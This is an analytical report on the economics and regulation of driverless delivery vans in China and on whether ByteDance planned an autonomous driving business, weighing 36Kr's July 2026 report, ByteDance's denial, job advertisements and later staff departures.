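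Once an operator supervises about ten vans, the number of parcels matters most, because doubling it halves the whole cost per parcel. The higher load in the table is realistic for some routes, since iResearch reports that Neolix's X6 has moved nearly 2,000 parcels in a day. With only one van per operator, the operator's pay makes up two-thirds of the cost and matters more than the price of the vehicle. At SF's ratio, a company needs more than eight vans per operator before it saves anything. Shanghai's limit of three would eliminate the saving on a route like SF's, although higher local wages for drivers would make the driverless van somewhat more competitive.

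Published comparisons often make the saving look larger. Economic Daily compared a van's cost of about 2,500 yuan a month with 7,000 to 9,000 yuan for a courier in a big city, but a van can't climb stairs or hand over a parcel. NetEase Tech's *物理AI，让自动驾驶迎来了“第二春”* (2026) mentioned a cost of 0.04 yuan per parcel. A van costing 2,500 yuan a month would match that figure if it carried 2,000 parcels every day and remote staff cost nothing extra.

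Last-mile delivery cost the courier company YTO 1.27 yuan per parcel in 2024, according to iResearch, so even a good saving on transport, such as 0.1 yuan per parcel, would cut the cost by only 8%. Rino.ai advertises cuts of 30% to 50%, which are plausible only if couriers use the time they save to deliver many more parcels.

### How vans get permission to use the road

For most of this period, a company needed separate permission in each city. In Beijing, for example, a joint working group of city agencies oversees the trials. A van may not make deliveries or earn delivery fees during road testing, and paid deliveries fall under a separate category, commercial demonstration. Beijing also requires tests on a closed course and at least 3 million yuan of liability insurance per van, according to Huang Wanqiong's *无人配送车如何罚谁担责？* (2026). Nanchang had its own technical rules and issued 147 special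 plates in 2025. By September 2026, more than 200 cities had opened some roads to the vans, but speed limits ranged from 15 to 45 km/h.

The Ministry of Public Security tried to make the rules more uniform with a national standard, GA/T 2388-2026, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Yizhan's *全国首部无人车“交规”实施，淘汰赛开始* (2026), an article from a courier industry blog, lists speed limits for delivery vans of 20 km/h on side roads and in bicycle lanes and 30 km/h on main roads, and a ban on expressways. New vans need crash tests, special plates, compulsory insurance and a tamper-proof data recorder. Existing vans have until 1 August 2027 to comply.

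The standard is only a recommendation, though. Police can use it to judge whether a van is operating properly, but they can't issue a fine based on it. Cities still decide which roads to open. In November, van companies were still telling Economic Daily that road access and regulation were their main problem, so Zhang was too optimistic in writing that the standard had ended the system of different rules in every city.

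A stricter mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human driver, according to Yin Haonan and Gong Mengze (2026), in *告别单一里程竞赛*. It covers passenger and goods vehicles, but its effect on small delivery vans will depend on how regulators classify them. This is still uncertain because the draft traffic law leaves these vans to separate rules.

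The classification also affects who pays after a crash. A delivery van fits the legal definition of a motor vehicle, but a motor vehicle needs a licensed driver, and the van has none. A police officer with long experience in Jiangxi told Huang that the operating company should compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever caused the fault. This works best if the van counts as a motor vehicle, because compulsory traffic insurance then applies. According to Yizhan's summary, the new standard also makes the operator responsible in normal operation, and the operator and manufacturer jointly responsible for a software failure. However, the standard is only recommended, so it can't settle such questions in court.

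To help with investigations, vans must record at least the 90 seconds before an accident. Huang reports that companies must keep the data for a year, while Yizhan gives 30 days. Huang's account is more detailed and comes from a legal newspaper, so it is probably more reliable.

### Accidents and enforcement

In June 2026, a driverless Neolix van in Qingdao ran into the back of a Tesla, which then hit a truck. Police found the van's operator entirely at fault. The operator had bought 3 million yuan of public liability insurance meant for places such as shopping centres and industrial parks, instead of the 5 million yuan of special cover that Qingdao required. According to Kong Deqi's 2026 commentary, *无人车追尾事故敲响新业态治理警钟*, the authorities had checked the paperwork but not whether the policy covered public roads.

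Two other cases involved poor management more than poor driving, and better driving software might not have prevented them. In May 2026 police in Jiangxi impounded a van that had a homemade number plate and was off its permitted route. On 31 August a Zelos van in Xi'an drove on the wrong side of the road during the school rush and blocked a bus. The company switched the van off and said the likely cause was a mistake in setting its route, according to The Beijing News's *西安一无人配送车高峰期逆行挡停公交车* (2026).

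Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported that three central government ministries told local authorities in April 2026 to check their road tests after "recent safety events". The order covered intelligent connected vehicles in general, so delivery vans may not have prompted it.

Shenzhen has the most useful local figures. Its vans drove just over 200,000 km in July 2026 and had 0.35 accidents per 10,000 km, or about seven accidents. Zhang compared this with 1.5 to 2 per 10,000 km for ordinary cars, but the comparison is poor because the vans drive slowly on easier roads and the figure for cars is hard to believe. It would mean that a typical driver has an accident every 5,000 to 7,000 km. The vans also broke their operating rules in about 8% of runs. Residents made 60 complaints, mostly about parking, and no law gives the vans a place to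 park.

### The routes other internet companies took

Chinese internet companies entered the business in different ways, mostly according to whether they already had goods to deliver.

| Company | Main involvement | Existing deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Combined Cainiao's vans with Zelos; also has links to Neolix through a fund | Parcels |
| Tencent | Bought a stake in Neolix in February 2026 | None on a similar scale |
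| JD.com | Has its own vans, buys from Neolix and works with the carmaker Changan | Parcels from its shops and other senders |
| Meituan | Has its own vans and invested in Zelos | Meals and groceries |
| Baidu | Runs robotaxis | None on a similar scale |

JD.com and Meituan had the clearest reason to build vans because they could test them on their own orders. Both received permission from Beijing in 2021, at the same time as Neolix. But neither did everything itself. EVMagz lists JD Logistics among Neolix's customers, and NetEase Tech names Meituan among Zelos's investors. Once specialist companies were making tens of thousands of vans, buying from them was probably cheaper than building everything alone.

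Alibaba has ties to both leading companies, Zelos and Neolix. Its logistics arm, Cainiao, agreed in January 2026 to invest in Zelos and combine its own driverless unit with it. An Alibaba-linked fund also joined Neolix's October round. Alibaba has also invested in robotaxis through the mobility company Hello, and its map service, Amap, is working on robotaxis with XPeng.

Tencent's stake in Neolix is the closest model for a company like ByteDance, which has plenty of money and AI researchers but no delivery network. Liu described the purchase as a way for Tencent to add to its work on AI and self-driving. Neolix's funding round in October 2025 had already included an unnamed "major Chinese internet company", according to SMM's *Chinese RoboVan solution developer Neolix raises over $600 million*, but there is no good evidence that this was Tencent. It is also not public whether Tencent gets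 any of Neolix's driving data, which shareholders don't receive automatically.

### What ByteDance would bring and what it would need

Courier companies normally deliver the orders from Douyin's online shops, which are the obvious source of parcels for a ByteDance fleet. At the depot, these orders join parcels from other shopping platforms, and the courier company or its local franchisee decides which vehicle takes them to the station. ByteDance could use Douyin's orders as a bargaining tool, but it would still have to persuade couriers to use its vans when they can already rent driverless vans elsewhere for 2,000 to 3,000 yuan a month each. JD.com has an easier job because it runs its own delivery network.

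People still load and unload the vans, and robots could help with that. ByteDance's robotics researchers might find loading a more useful problem than driving, because other companies have made more progress with driving. However, a warehouse robot works on a floor that its operator can rearrange and close off, so ByteDance would learn little about traffic from working with one.

ByteDance could easily pay for a fleet. On the assumptions above, 1,000 vans would cost about 42 million yuan a year (about $6 million), including the vehicles. Catching up with Neolix on data would be much harder, because at 23 km per van per day, those vans would need about 31 years to drive the 260 million km Neolix has already covered. A research team could learn something useful from less driving, but a company trying to compete with Neolix might need that much.

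Zhou Guang, the chief executive of DeepRoute, told Liu that big technology companies enter self-driving to gain a foothold in physical AI, not to earn licence fees. In July, NetEase Tech similarly guessed that ByteDance would use delivery vans to collect data for its world model and later for robots. Neither article offers evidence that ByteDance has such a plan.

ByteDance invested in the self-driving company QCraft in 2021, so it already has an indirect connection to the driverless delivery business. QCraft and Chery have developed a Level 4 delivery vehicle that operates in Suzhou, Jinhua and Wuhu, according to NetEase Tech. If ByteDance wanted vans for research, partnering with QCraft would be much quicker than building its own, although nothing suggests that QCraft shares its recordings with ByteDance.

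ByteDance could also earn money from driverless logistics by selling computing to van companies through Volcano Engine, which would be a much smaller step than operating its own vans. Neolix plans to spend part of its October funding on collecting data and training driving models, the kind of work Volcano Engine's training platforms are designed for.

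## 13 and 14 July 2026: the report and the denial

36Kr reported both that Seed had a self-driving project and that Volcano Engine might get a driverless logistics business. In a response printed in the same article, ByteDance ruled out a smart driving business, but it did not rule out research or call the report false. The jobs on its recruitment site the next day suggest that it was also selling, or wanted to sell, tools to companies that develop driving systems. An unannounced logistics business is also possible, but the only direct evidence for it is one thinly sourced claim.

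### What 36Kr's sources told it

36Kr named none of its sources, but it described them, and it relied on different people for different claims:

| Claim | Source, as 36Kr described it |
|---|---|
| ByteDance is exploring a move into autonomous driving, and Zhou Chang's world model team runs the project | Several people in the industry |
| The uses that interest ByteDance include driverless logistics, which belongs to Volcano Engine's car division | A further source |
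| ByteDance has had business discussions with leading self-driving teams, and its project is in early preparation | People close to ByteDance |
| ByteDance has approached many leading specialists in assisted or autonomous driving, and some plan to join | Apparently the same people |

The first claim has the most sources, but they may not be independent. People outside ByteDance would most easily have heard of the project when ByteDance tried to hire them or asked for a meeting, so several of them could be repeating what the same recruiter told them. A candidate would probably know which team the job was in, but not whether ByteDance's management had approved a business.

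The logistics claim is the weakest. The Chinese phrase (另有消息人士) leaves open whether 36Kr had one further source or several. Stumpf took it to mean one in *The Company Behind TikTok Could Get Into The Autonomous Car Race*, an article on the car news site InsideEVs. In the same sentence, 36Kr wrote that ByteDance was only "interested in" driverless logistics, but that "this business" already "belongs to" Volcano Engine's car division. Perhaps people there were working on it, or perhaps the division would run it if it started. Logistics was only one of the possible uses, and 36Kr didn't call it the first or the main one.

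It makes sense that the Seed and Volcano Engine units both appear in the story. Volcano Engine already sells ByteDance's Doubao model to carmakers, and it could sell a driving model from Seed the same way.

The hiring claim is plausible but vague. 36Kr wrote that ByteDance had sent out *yaoyue* (邀约), "invitations", which could mean anything from a recruiter's message to a formal offer. Stumpf described these as job offers. 36Kr gave no number of people, named nobody who was joining, and mentioned no budget, vehicle, city or partner for the project. Someone inside an advanced project would probably have known at least one of these, so the lack of detail fits a project in early preparation.

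### What 36Kr added itself

Most of the article is 36Kr's own analysis of why ByteDance would want to do this and what it would mean for the industry. 36Kr mainly argues that autonomous driving would be a training ground for embodied intelligence. Vehicles would collect data from the physical world, which ByteDance would use to improve its world model, and the better model would then help its robots.

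36Kr supported this with remarks by Elon Musk, who has said that Tesla's billions of miles of road data also help it build its Optimus robot. According to Musk, Optimus would have been an order of magnitude harder to develop if Tesla hadn't worked on self-driving cars first. But Tesla collects its data from cars that customers have bought. ByteDance sells no cars, so it would have to pay for vehicles or persuade another company to share its recordings. The comparison explains why ByteDance might want a fleet, but it isn't evidence that it was planning one.

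The industry insider who told 36Kr that ByteDance could close the gap in driving models also thought the company could start late and still overtake its rivals, because it had plenty of money to spend. Nothing in the article suggests that the insider knew about the project.

36Kr is also more definite in its analysis than in its reporting. It first describes ByteDance as "exploring" autonomous driving, but in the last sentence it writes about the uncertainty that ByteDance's "entry" could bring to the industry. None of its sources had told it that ByteDance had decided to enter.

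### The order of publication

36Kr asked ByteDance for comment before publishing its article. The earliest known copy, from 15:36 Beijing time on 13 July, already contains the company's answer. TechNode reported on 13 July that ByteDance was exploring autonomous driving, and on 14 July ran the headline that ByteDance denied plans for a smart driving business, so English readers could easily think the company took a day to respond.

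| Beijing time | Outlet | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July, 15:36 | 36Kr, on Phoenix's site | The claims and the answer |
| 15:44 | DoNews, automatic summary | The claims and a distorted version of the answer |
| 16:35 | Yicai | The claims and the answer |
| 16:38 | TMTPost | The claims only |
| 16:52 | TMTPost | The answer, with a short summary of the claims |
| 16:56 | DoNews, staff article | The claims and the answer |
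| 16:56 | Phoenix Tech | The answer, with a short summary of the claims |
| 17:29 | TechNode | The claims and the answer |
| 18:39 | The Paper, on Sina's site | The answer, the claims and earlier denials |
| 14 July, 13:55 | TechNode | The answer, with a short summary of the claims |

A website can change an article without changing its timestamp, so the 15:36 copy alone doesn't prove that the answer was there from the beginning. But the automatic summary on DoNews paraphrased the answer eight minutes later, so if 36Kr did add it after publication, it did so within those eight minutes.

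TMTPost covered the story in two items. The first repeated 36Kr's claims but left out ByteDance's response. The second, published fourteen minutes later, reported the response as separate news, citing STAR Market Daily, a Shanghai financial news outlet that TechNode calls China Star Market. TechNode also published two items, over two days. Its first already mentioned that ByteDance had no plan for a smart driving business, and its second repeated this unchanged position from STAR Market Daily.

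ByteDance answered a reporter's question before 36Kr published the report, so its denial looks less like a reaction to unwelcome publicity than one issued a day later would. 36Kr evidently thought the answer was compatible with a headline about ByteDance exploring autonomous driving.

### What ByteDance's answer rules out

ByteDance gave 36Kr, STAR Market Daily, Phoenix Tech and The Paper the same sentence, except that the later versions specify "AI" large models. It was therefore a prepared statement, and somebody at ByteDance had probably checked the wording. None of the four outlets reported a follow-up question, such as whether "smart driving" includes delivery vans.

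In the first half of the sentence, ByteDance confirmed that it does a lot of "early research and exploration" at the frontier of large models, including in physical AI. 36Kr's headline used the same Chinese word for "exploration", *tansuo* (探索). ByteDance applied the word to physical AI in general, which includes driving, so this half doesn't contradict the headline.

The second half, 并没有做智能驾驶业务的计划, is the denial. It literally means that ByteDance does not have a plan to do a smart driving business. The first character, *bing* (并), emphasizes the negative and usually signals that the listener may have assumed otherwise, so the sentence sounds slightly more like a correction in Chinese than in English.

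The scope of ByteDance's denial depends largely on the word *yewu* (业务), "business", which Chinese technology companies use for work that involves products or customers. 36Kr called the work at Seed a "project" (项目) and used *yewu* for the driverless logistics at Volcano Engine. The denial therefore hardly applies to the Seed project. It contradicts the logistics claim only if driverless delivery counts as smart driving, which is unclear because "smart driving" is a loose term.

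ByteDance could also truthfully deny having a "plan" while its managers were looking into the business, and even interviewing people for it, if no one had approved a plan yet. The denial covers only the company's position in July 2026. But it was false if ByteDance had already decided to run delivery vans and regarded that as smart driving.

ByteDance didn't mention driving research, Zhou's team, talks with other companies, hiring or logistics. 36Kr wrote that it had asked ByteDance to verify the claims, so the company probably knew about all of them, although the exact questions are not public. This silence is weak evidence, because companies often refuse to discuss hiring or negotiations even when they have nothing to hide.

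ByteDance did not call the July 2026 report untrue, which is somewhat better evidence. Its January 2026 denial of car-making plans began with "This is untrue", according to Chen in *ByteDance denies car-making plans, underscores AI services role for automakers*. Volcano Engine had called the "Doubao car" story of July 2025 entirely unfounded, and in June 2026 ByteDance described the reports about Saidou as inaccurate. The lack of such wording this time suggests the report was at least partly right, though ByteDance might also avoid calling a report untrue if it mixed true and false claims.

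### How other outlets changed the story

Several outlets reported a broader denial than ByteDance had made. The Paper wrote in its headline that ByteDance "denies" a move into autonomous driving, then gave the narrower statement after a colon. In the National Business Daily headline, Liu left out "business" and wrote that ByteDance denied a *buju* (布局) in smart driving. That word can cover investments and research, which ByteDance had not denied, as well as products. Stumpf went furthest and wrote that ByteDance "denies the rumors", which would include the reported talks and hiring.

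Yicai Global (2026) wrote that ByteDance had denied a media report that it planned to enter the intelligent driving business. 36Kr had actually written about exploring autonomous driving, and "smart driving business" was ByteDance's own phrase. Yicai Global left the denial unchanged but put ByteDance's words into the report, which made the two match exactly.

STAR Market Daily's summary of the claims had a similar effect. It mentioned autonomous driving, logistics and Volcano Engine, but not Seed. Anyone who read only this version would think the whole story was about a business in a sales unit, and that ByteDance had denied all of it. Phoenix Tech and TechNode's second item also left out Seed.

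DoNews's automatic summary erred in the opposite direction, reporting that ByteDance had "not yet" set up a smart driving business as a formal project. ByteDance had not used the word "yet", which implies that one might be coming. The page carries a notice that an AI model wrote the text. An article by DoNews staff an hour later quoted ByteDance's answer correctly.

### The job advertisements of 14 July

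The best new evidence came from ByteDance's own recruitment site. Liu searched it on 14 July and found several open jobs connected with driving:

- an expert in testing smart driving systems by simulation (智驾仿真评测专家);
- a multimodal algorithm engineer for an "autonomous driving cloud" (自动驾驶云);
- a product manager for large models for smart driving (智驾大模型产品经理);
- a senior sales manager for the car industry.

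The product manager would follow the autonomous driving industry, decide how ByteDance could apply large models to the *development* of autonomous driving, and work out how to make money from them. ByteDance preferred candidates with at least a year's experience of large model or autonomous driving products. That much experience would suit someone planning a tool for other companies' engineers better than someone setting up a fleet.

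The title contains *zhijia* (智驾), the usual short form of "smart driving", so ByteDance was looking for someone to plan how to earn money from smart driving models a day after it had denied having any plan for a smart driving business. The two are consistent only if ByteDance doesn't count selling tools to driving developers as a smart driving business. Volcano Engine had already made that distinction in its July 2025 denial.

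A later job advertisement supports this interpretation. In August 2026, ByteDance was recruiting for a team called Global AI & Cloud Solution, whose customers include carmakers, parts suppliers, dealers and construction machinery makers. The advertisement lists "intelligent driving", along with smart cockpits and digital marketing, as an area the team covers for these customers.

There is little evidence for Liu's claim that the hiring was at odds with the denial. The article doesn't date the advertisements, so ByteDance may have posted them long before 36Kr's report. It also doesn't identify the unit behind each job, although the cloud and sales jobs sound like Volcano Engine. The simulation expert could work on a product for customers or on Seed's own research, since both need a way to test driving software without using real roads.

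None of the jobs Liu named involves running vehicles. A company preparing a delivery fleet would eventually need people to manage depots, supervise vans remotely and apply for road permits. But Liu gave only examples, and an early-stage project might not have advertised those jobs yet.

### Four explanations

The claims, the denial and the job advertisements leave four explanations. Each would lead one to expect different things, both in July and later:

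| Explanation | What it predicts for July | What would set it apart later |
|---|---|---|
| The report was wrong | ByteDance calls it untrue and has no driving work at Seed | 36Kr corrects it, or the supposed recruits deny that ByteDance approached them |
| The work was research only | Research jobs and papers, with no sales plan | More papers or test results, but still no product or customer |
| ByteDance wanted to supply driving developers | Cloud, simulation and sales jobs; meetings with driving companies | A driving model or simulator with a price or a named customer |
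| ByteDance was preparing a business without acknowledging it | Approaches to experienced driving engineers; later, jobs in fleet operations | Vans, road permits, insurance or contracts with courier companies |

The report was probably not entirely wrong. UniUGP had already shown that Seed was doing driving research, so 36Kr wouldn't have needed a secret source for that part. But 36Kr could still have been wrong about other parts. For example, if an engineer heard from a recruiter about the autonomous driving cloud, and someone else mentioned that Zhou's team was working on driving, a reporter could have combined the cloud product and the research topic into one project that didn't exist in that form. The logistics claim is the most likely to be a mistake of this kind, because the fewest people seem to have confirmed it.

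A pure research project would fit ByteDance's answer and the role of Zhou's team very well. It would also explain the talks with driving companies, if Seed wanted to use their recordings. But 36Kr described the talks as business discussions, and a research project wouldn't explain why a source would connect the work with Volcano Engine. It also wouldn't explain the product manager job, although that job may have had nothing to do with Seed.

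The report and the denial both make more sense if ByteDance plans to supply companies that develop autonomous driving. It would have good reason to meet leading driving companies, since they would be potential customers, and experienced driving engineers would know what those customers need. "Driverless logistics" could then mean selling computing or models to van companies such as Neolix and Zelos.

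The job advertisements don't prove that this is what 36Kr's sources had heard about. Volcano Engine would probably have advertised similar jobs for its existing training platforms even if Zhou's team had no driving project. This explanation would account for the whole report only if Volcano Engine also wanted to sell Seed's world model, perhaps as a simulator for testing driving software. That is plausible, but none of the advertisements mentions it.

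An unacknowledged business fits 36Kr's account most closely, including the early preparation, the approaches to engineers and the business's place in Volcano Engine. ByteDance would also have had a motive to keep quiet, because carmakers and driving companies that train their models on Volcano Engine's platforms might leave if they thought their supplier was becoming a competitor. But a company with no such plans would have the same reason to deny a false report quickly, so the motive doesn't help to establish whether ByteDance had any.

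This explanation also requires the denial to have been false or misleading. ByteDance could have been lying, excluding delivery vans from "smart driving", or saying only that nobody had approved a plan yet. The second and third possibilities are realistic, and either would make the denial literally true but misleading. Nobody reported a vehicle, a permit or a logistics partner in July, but that is weak evidence against a business so early in its preparation.

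The most likely explanation of the July evidence is therefore that Seed is doing research and Volcano Engine is providing tools for driving developers. Together, these account for nearly everything except the logistics claim, if it is read literally. Of the four explanations, a delivery business would be the easiest to confirm later, because vans on public roads need official permission and attract attention, while research and cloud contracts can stay private for years.

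### Was the denial really a confirmation?

Some commentators treated ByteDance's answer as an admission. NetEase Tech called the answer watertight, but took it to mean that the project is happening and should not be valued like Waymo yet. This reading is partly reasonable, because ByteDance had confirmed research in physical AI and had not ruled out driving research, and NetEase Tech was not claiming that a robotaxi service was about to start.

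ByteDance's statement that it does early research in physical AI is poor evidence that a driving project exists. The company has a robotics team, so the statement could be true even if nobody at Seed had ever worked on driving.

An invented example shows how little the answer might change. Suppose a reader of 36Kr's claims thinks there is a 60% chance that the project exists. If it does, there is a 50% chance that ByteDance would answer as it did. If it doesn't, the chance is 30%, because ByteDance would more often call the report untrue. The probability that the project exists, given the answer, is:

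$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.71$$

The answer raises the reader's estimate from 60% to 71%, which is far from confirmation. If ByteDance were equally likely to give this answer in both cases, the estimate would stay at 60%. UniUGP and the job advertisements are better evidence that ByteDance was interested in autonomous driving, because a company without that interest would be much less likely to produce them.

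NetEase Tech then went well beyond both the answer and 36Kr's report. It called driverless logistics the "first stop" and presented its guess about collecting data with vans as a ByteDance plan of at least three years, without giving a source. The plan closely follows 36Kr's speculation, including the same argument from Musk, so the two articles aren't independent support for it.

One of NetEase Tech's numbers is also hard to believe. It wrote that a self-driving vehicle in the city meets tens of thousands of kinds of unusual situation a day, compared with a few hundred for a robot moving boxes in a warehouse. A van that covers 23 km a day, roughly the average that Neolix's figures imply, would have to meet a new kind about every metre to reach 20,000. The article was aimed at investors and went on to promote six unlisted self-driving companies, so NetEase Tech had a reason to make ByteDance's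 arrival sound important.

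## August to December 2026: what happened afterwards

36Kr's July article reappeared in August with no new reporting. Zhou Chang, whose team the article had named, reportedly left ByteDance at the end of October to found a physical AI company. A few days earlier, a person close to ByteDance had denied that Zhou had left. The departure makes it unclear who would run a driving project at Seed, but it is poor evidence about whether ByteDance planned a driving business.

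### The same article again in August

36Kr's article reappeared on 24 and 25 August, six weeks after it first came out. The passages that Yicai and DoNews had taken from the July version, including the claims about driverless logistics, talks with driving companies and approaches to engineers, are almost word for word the same in August. The article is easy to mistake for a second report because the Chinese copy on Phoenix's site has a new date and 36Kr still described the project as "currently" in early preparation.

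36Kr's quotation of ByteDance's answer changed by one word, from "large models" in July to "AI large models" in August. Other outlets had already published the longer wording in July, so 36Kr probably revised the quotation without asking ByteDance again.

36Kr doesn't seem to have updated its analysis either. The August copy doesn't mention Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance had released on 31 July, even though a better video generator would have suited 36Kr's argument about world models. The August copies therefore add no support for the original claims, and "currently" should be read as mid-July.

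### New departments at Seed

Seed did reorganise that month. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) listed four new departments in the team that builds ByteDance's general models. One handles training data, and two adapt finished models for work and for conversation. The fourth is called Horizon RL. RL presumably stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The name has no obvious connection with Horizon Robotics, which supplies driving systems.

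In mid-October, Seed added a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, whose duties include safety evaluation and work with outside testers, according to Phoenix Tech. None of the five departments is for driving, but this is weak evidence against a driving project. 36Kr had reported that the project was under Zhou, not in the general model team, and a project in early preparation would be unlikely to need its own department.

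### Zhou Chang's departure

On 26 October, The Paper reported a rumour that Zhou had resigned (*Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？*, 2026). According to the rumour, he was going to start a company, perhaps in embodied intelligence, and well-known funds, big technology companies and leading AI start-ups were already in contact with him. A person close to ByteDance told The Paper that Zhou "has not left".

Red Star News, an outlet based in Chengdu, published the same answer that evening and attributed it to its own contact close to ByteDance. This suggests that people at ByteDance had agreed on the answer, although both outlets may have spoken to the same person. ByteDance did not issue the denial in its own name.

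On 31 October the Chinese business outlet Z Finance reported that Zhou had left to start a physical AI company with backing from a leading dollar fund (one that raises its money in dollars, mostly from outside China). Phoenix Tech's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026), which relayed the report that morning, said the investor, the amount and the valuation were not public. ByteDance had not commented again by then.

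DoNews' *字节跳动Seed负责人周畅离职创业，聚焦物理AI* (2026) went further, giving 30 October as the date of Zhou's departure and calling it confirmed. It named no source for either claim, and according to a notice on the page, an AI model wrote the text. TMTPost's November report that Zhou had left is somewhat better evidence, but it too may rest on Z Finance's report.

Even so, the departure is probably real. The earlier rumour matches Z Finance's account quite closely. Someone at or near ByteDance quickly answered that rumour, but in the five weeks after Z Finance's more definite report, neither ByteDance nor Zhou seems to have contradicted or confirmed it.

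The name and product of Zhou's company were apparently still not public by 5 December. The rumour's mention of embodied intelligence makes robots a little more likely than vehicles, but is too vague to rule out autonomous driving.

### Who took over the work

Zhou's responsibilities had shrunk before he left. In the second half of 2026, more of his work went to Zeng Yan, according to Phoenix Tech. Zeng was born in 1997, joined ByteDance from university in 2021 and did key work on the video generator Seedance 2.0. She argued for training a larger model and for the computing power it needed, and eventually won the support of Zhou and Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed.

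Zeng was not necessarily Zhou's successor, however. Z Finance reported that an unnamed employee from the TikTok team might take over Zhou's work. It also reported that Zeng was hiring more language model researchers and that her responsibilities would probably grow. Both accounts could be true if Zeng had already taken over part of Zhou's job and the TikTok employee was to get the rest.

It is therefore unclear who is in charge of the driving project, if it still exists. None of the October reports mentions driving among Zhou's responsibilities. The Paper's omission is slightly surprising, because it had covered the driving story in July. But a short news item about a resignation would not necessarily list every project, especially one only in early preparation.

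Z Finance's report also doesn't explain why Zhou's role had narrowed. ByteDance may have wanted Zeng to run video generation after the success of Seedance 2.0, or Zhou may have been handing over work before leaving. Neither reason would have anything to do with vehicles. Zhou could also have left because ByteDance decided against a driving business he wanted to build, but there is no evidence of this.

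### Former ByteDance researchers and their start-ups

Someone in Zhou's position might leave for simpler reasons. *世界模型赛道挤满字节旧部* (2026), an article by the start-up news outlet Xiaofanzhuo on the site Huxiu, traced more than ten important ByteDance employees who had left since 2023 to work on world models or related technology. Wang Changhu, who had led computer vision at ByteDance's AI Lab, founded the video company behind PixVerse. By July 2026, the company's latest funding round, led by Alibaba, had raised 2.98 billion yuan (about $440 million).

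Far more junior people were also raising money. Tian Keyu, a former ByteDance intern, reportedly raised tens of millions of dollars for a world model company at a valuation of about $200 million. Yuan Zehuan, a former technical lead at the AI Lab, left to build general models for physical AI. A manager who had run video generation, world models and robotics could expect at least as much interest from investors.

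Other people were leaving Seed too, so Zhou's departure is weak evidence of trouble in any one project. On 2 November, Phoenix Tech relayed a report that Huang Wenhao, who was in charge of evaluating Seed's models, had recently left and might start a company. As far as the report shows, Huang had not worked on driving.

### How the October denial compares with the July one

The two denials look similar in headlines, but they differ in who made them and how easy they are to check:

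| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | ByteDance, in a prepared statement | An unnamed person close to ByteDance |
| The claim in circulation | ByteDance was exploring autonomous driving | Zhou had handed in his notice |
| What the speaker denied | A plan for a smart driving business | That Zhou had left |
| How specific the denial was | It depends on what "plan", "smart driving" and "business" mean | It concerns one person's employment on one day |
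| How soon events tested it | Still hard to test after almost five months | Within five days |

The October denial didn't fully address the rumour. Chinese law normally requires employees to give 30 days' notice, and they remain employed until it ends, so Zhou could have resigned early in October and still been an employee on the 26th. If DoNews has the right date, the denial remained literally true for another four days.

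The Paper's headline obscured this gap. It was worded as a question about whether Zhou had "left", followed by a denial from a person close to ByteDance, but the rumour in the text was that Zhou had *asked* to leave. *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* (2026), a short item from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), used the same headline two minutes later. Readers who saw only the headline would have thought the denial covered the whole story.

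The person may also have had an honest reason for this answer. A resignation is not final in practice while the company is still trying to change the employee's mind, and ByteDance had been using stock options to keep its researchers. The person may also not have known about the resignation, or Zhou may have already left and the denial may have been false. There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

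The episode is a good reason to read denials from ByteDance's side literally. "Has not left" did not mean "is not leaving", and the July statement may be just as narrow. But the episode doesn't show that the July statement was false. An anonymous contact risks little by misleading people about a colleague, while ByteDance made the July statement in its own name and would face more embarrassment if the statement proved untrue.

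### Robotics jobs in late October

On 27 October, the day after the denial, Seed advertised dozens of robotics jobs, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance Enters Humanoid Robotics Race as Unitree Debuts Advanced Model* (2026). The fields included hardware design, dexterous hands, speed reducer control, physics simulation and data algorithms. A speed reducer is a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a robot's joint slowly and with more force.

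The headline goes too far, because ByteDance had not announced a humanoid robot and Seed already had a robotics team. Some of the jobs may have been replacements, since Xiaofanzhuo had reported in August that Kong Tao, the head of ByteDance's robotics team, was preparing to start his own company. But dozens of jobs, many in hardware, suggest that ByteDance was expanding the work.

Robot hands and speed reducers have no obvious use in a delivery van. Physics simulation is useful for both robots and vehicles, but ChinaTechNews described all the jobs as part of an effort in embodied AI. Its list includes no driving jobs, but that alone doesn't show that ByteDance had stopped recruiting for them, because the ones Liu found in July sounded mostly like Volcano Engine's and would not necessarily appear among Seed's.

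The jobs do weaken 36Kr's argument that vehicles would help ByteDance collect data for its robots. By October ByteDance was hiring people to build robot hardware, which could collect such data directly. It could still want vehicles, but it evidently didn't have to wait for them before working on robots.

### AIVA's first car

In the August copy of its article, 36Kr expected the AIVA ME7, the car with ByteDance's Doubao cockpit, to go on sale before the end of 2026, and still named DeepRoute as AIVA's partner for assisted driving. The ME7 made its public debut around the beginning of October, but that alone doesn't show that customers could buy the car by 5 December.

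DeepRoute's role has little bearing on driverless logistics, because a company could run delivery vans with its own software and still buy or recommend another company's for a family car.

### Vehicles, permits and named hires

The reports on Zhou, the reorganisation and the robotics jobs don't mention a ByteDance delivery vehicle, a test permit or a driving subsidiary. They also don't mention a new investment in a driving company or name an engineer who joined ByteDance from one. These omissions are very weak evidence that ByteDance had none of these, because the reports are about other subjects.

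Better evidence would come from city approvals for delivery vans and from China's company register, which lists subsidiaries and shareholders. But a project could be hard to recognise in those records if a partner such as QCraft held the permit and ByteDance supplied only the model. New hires would be even easier to miss, since engineers can change jobs without an announcement.
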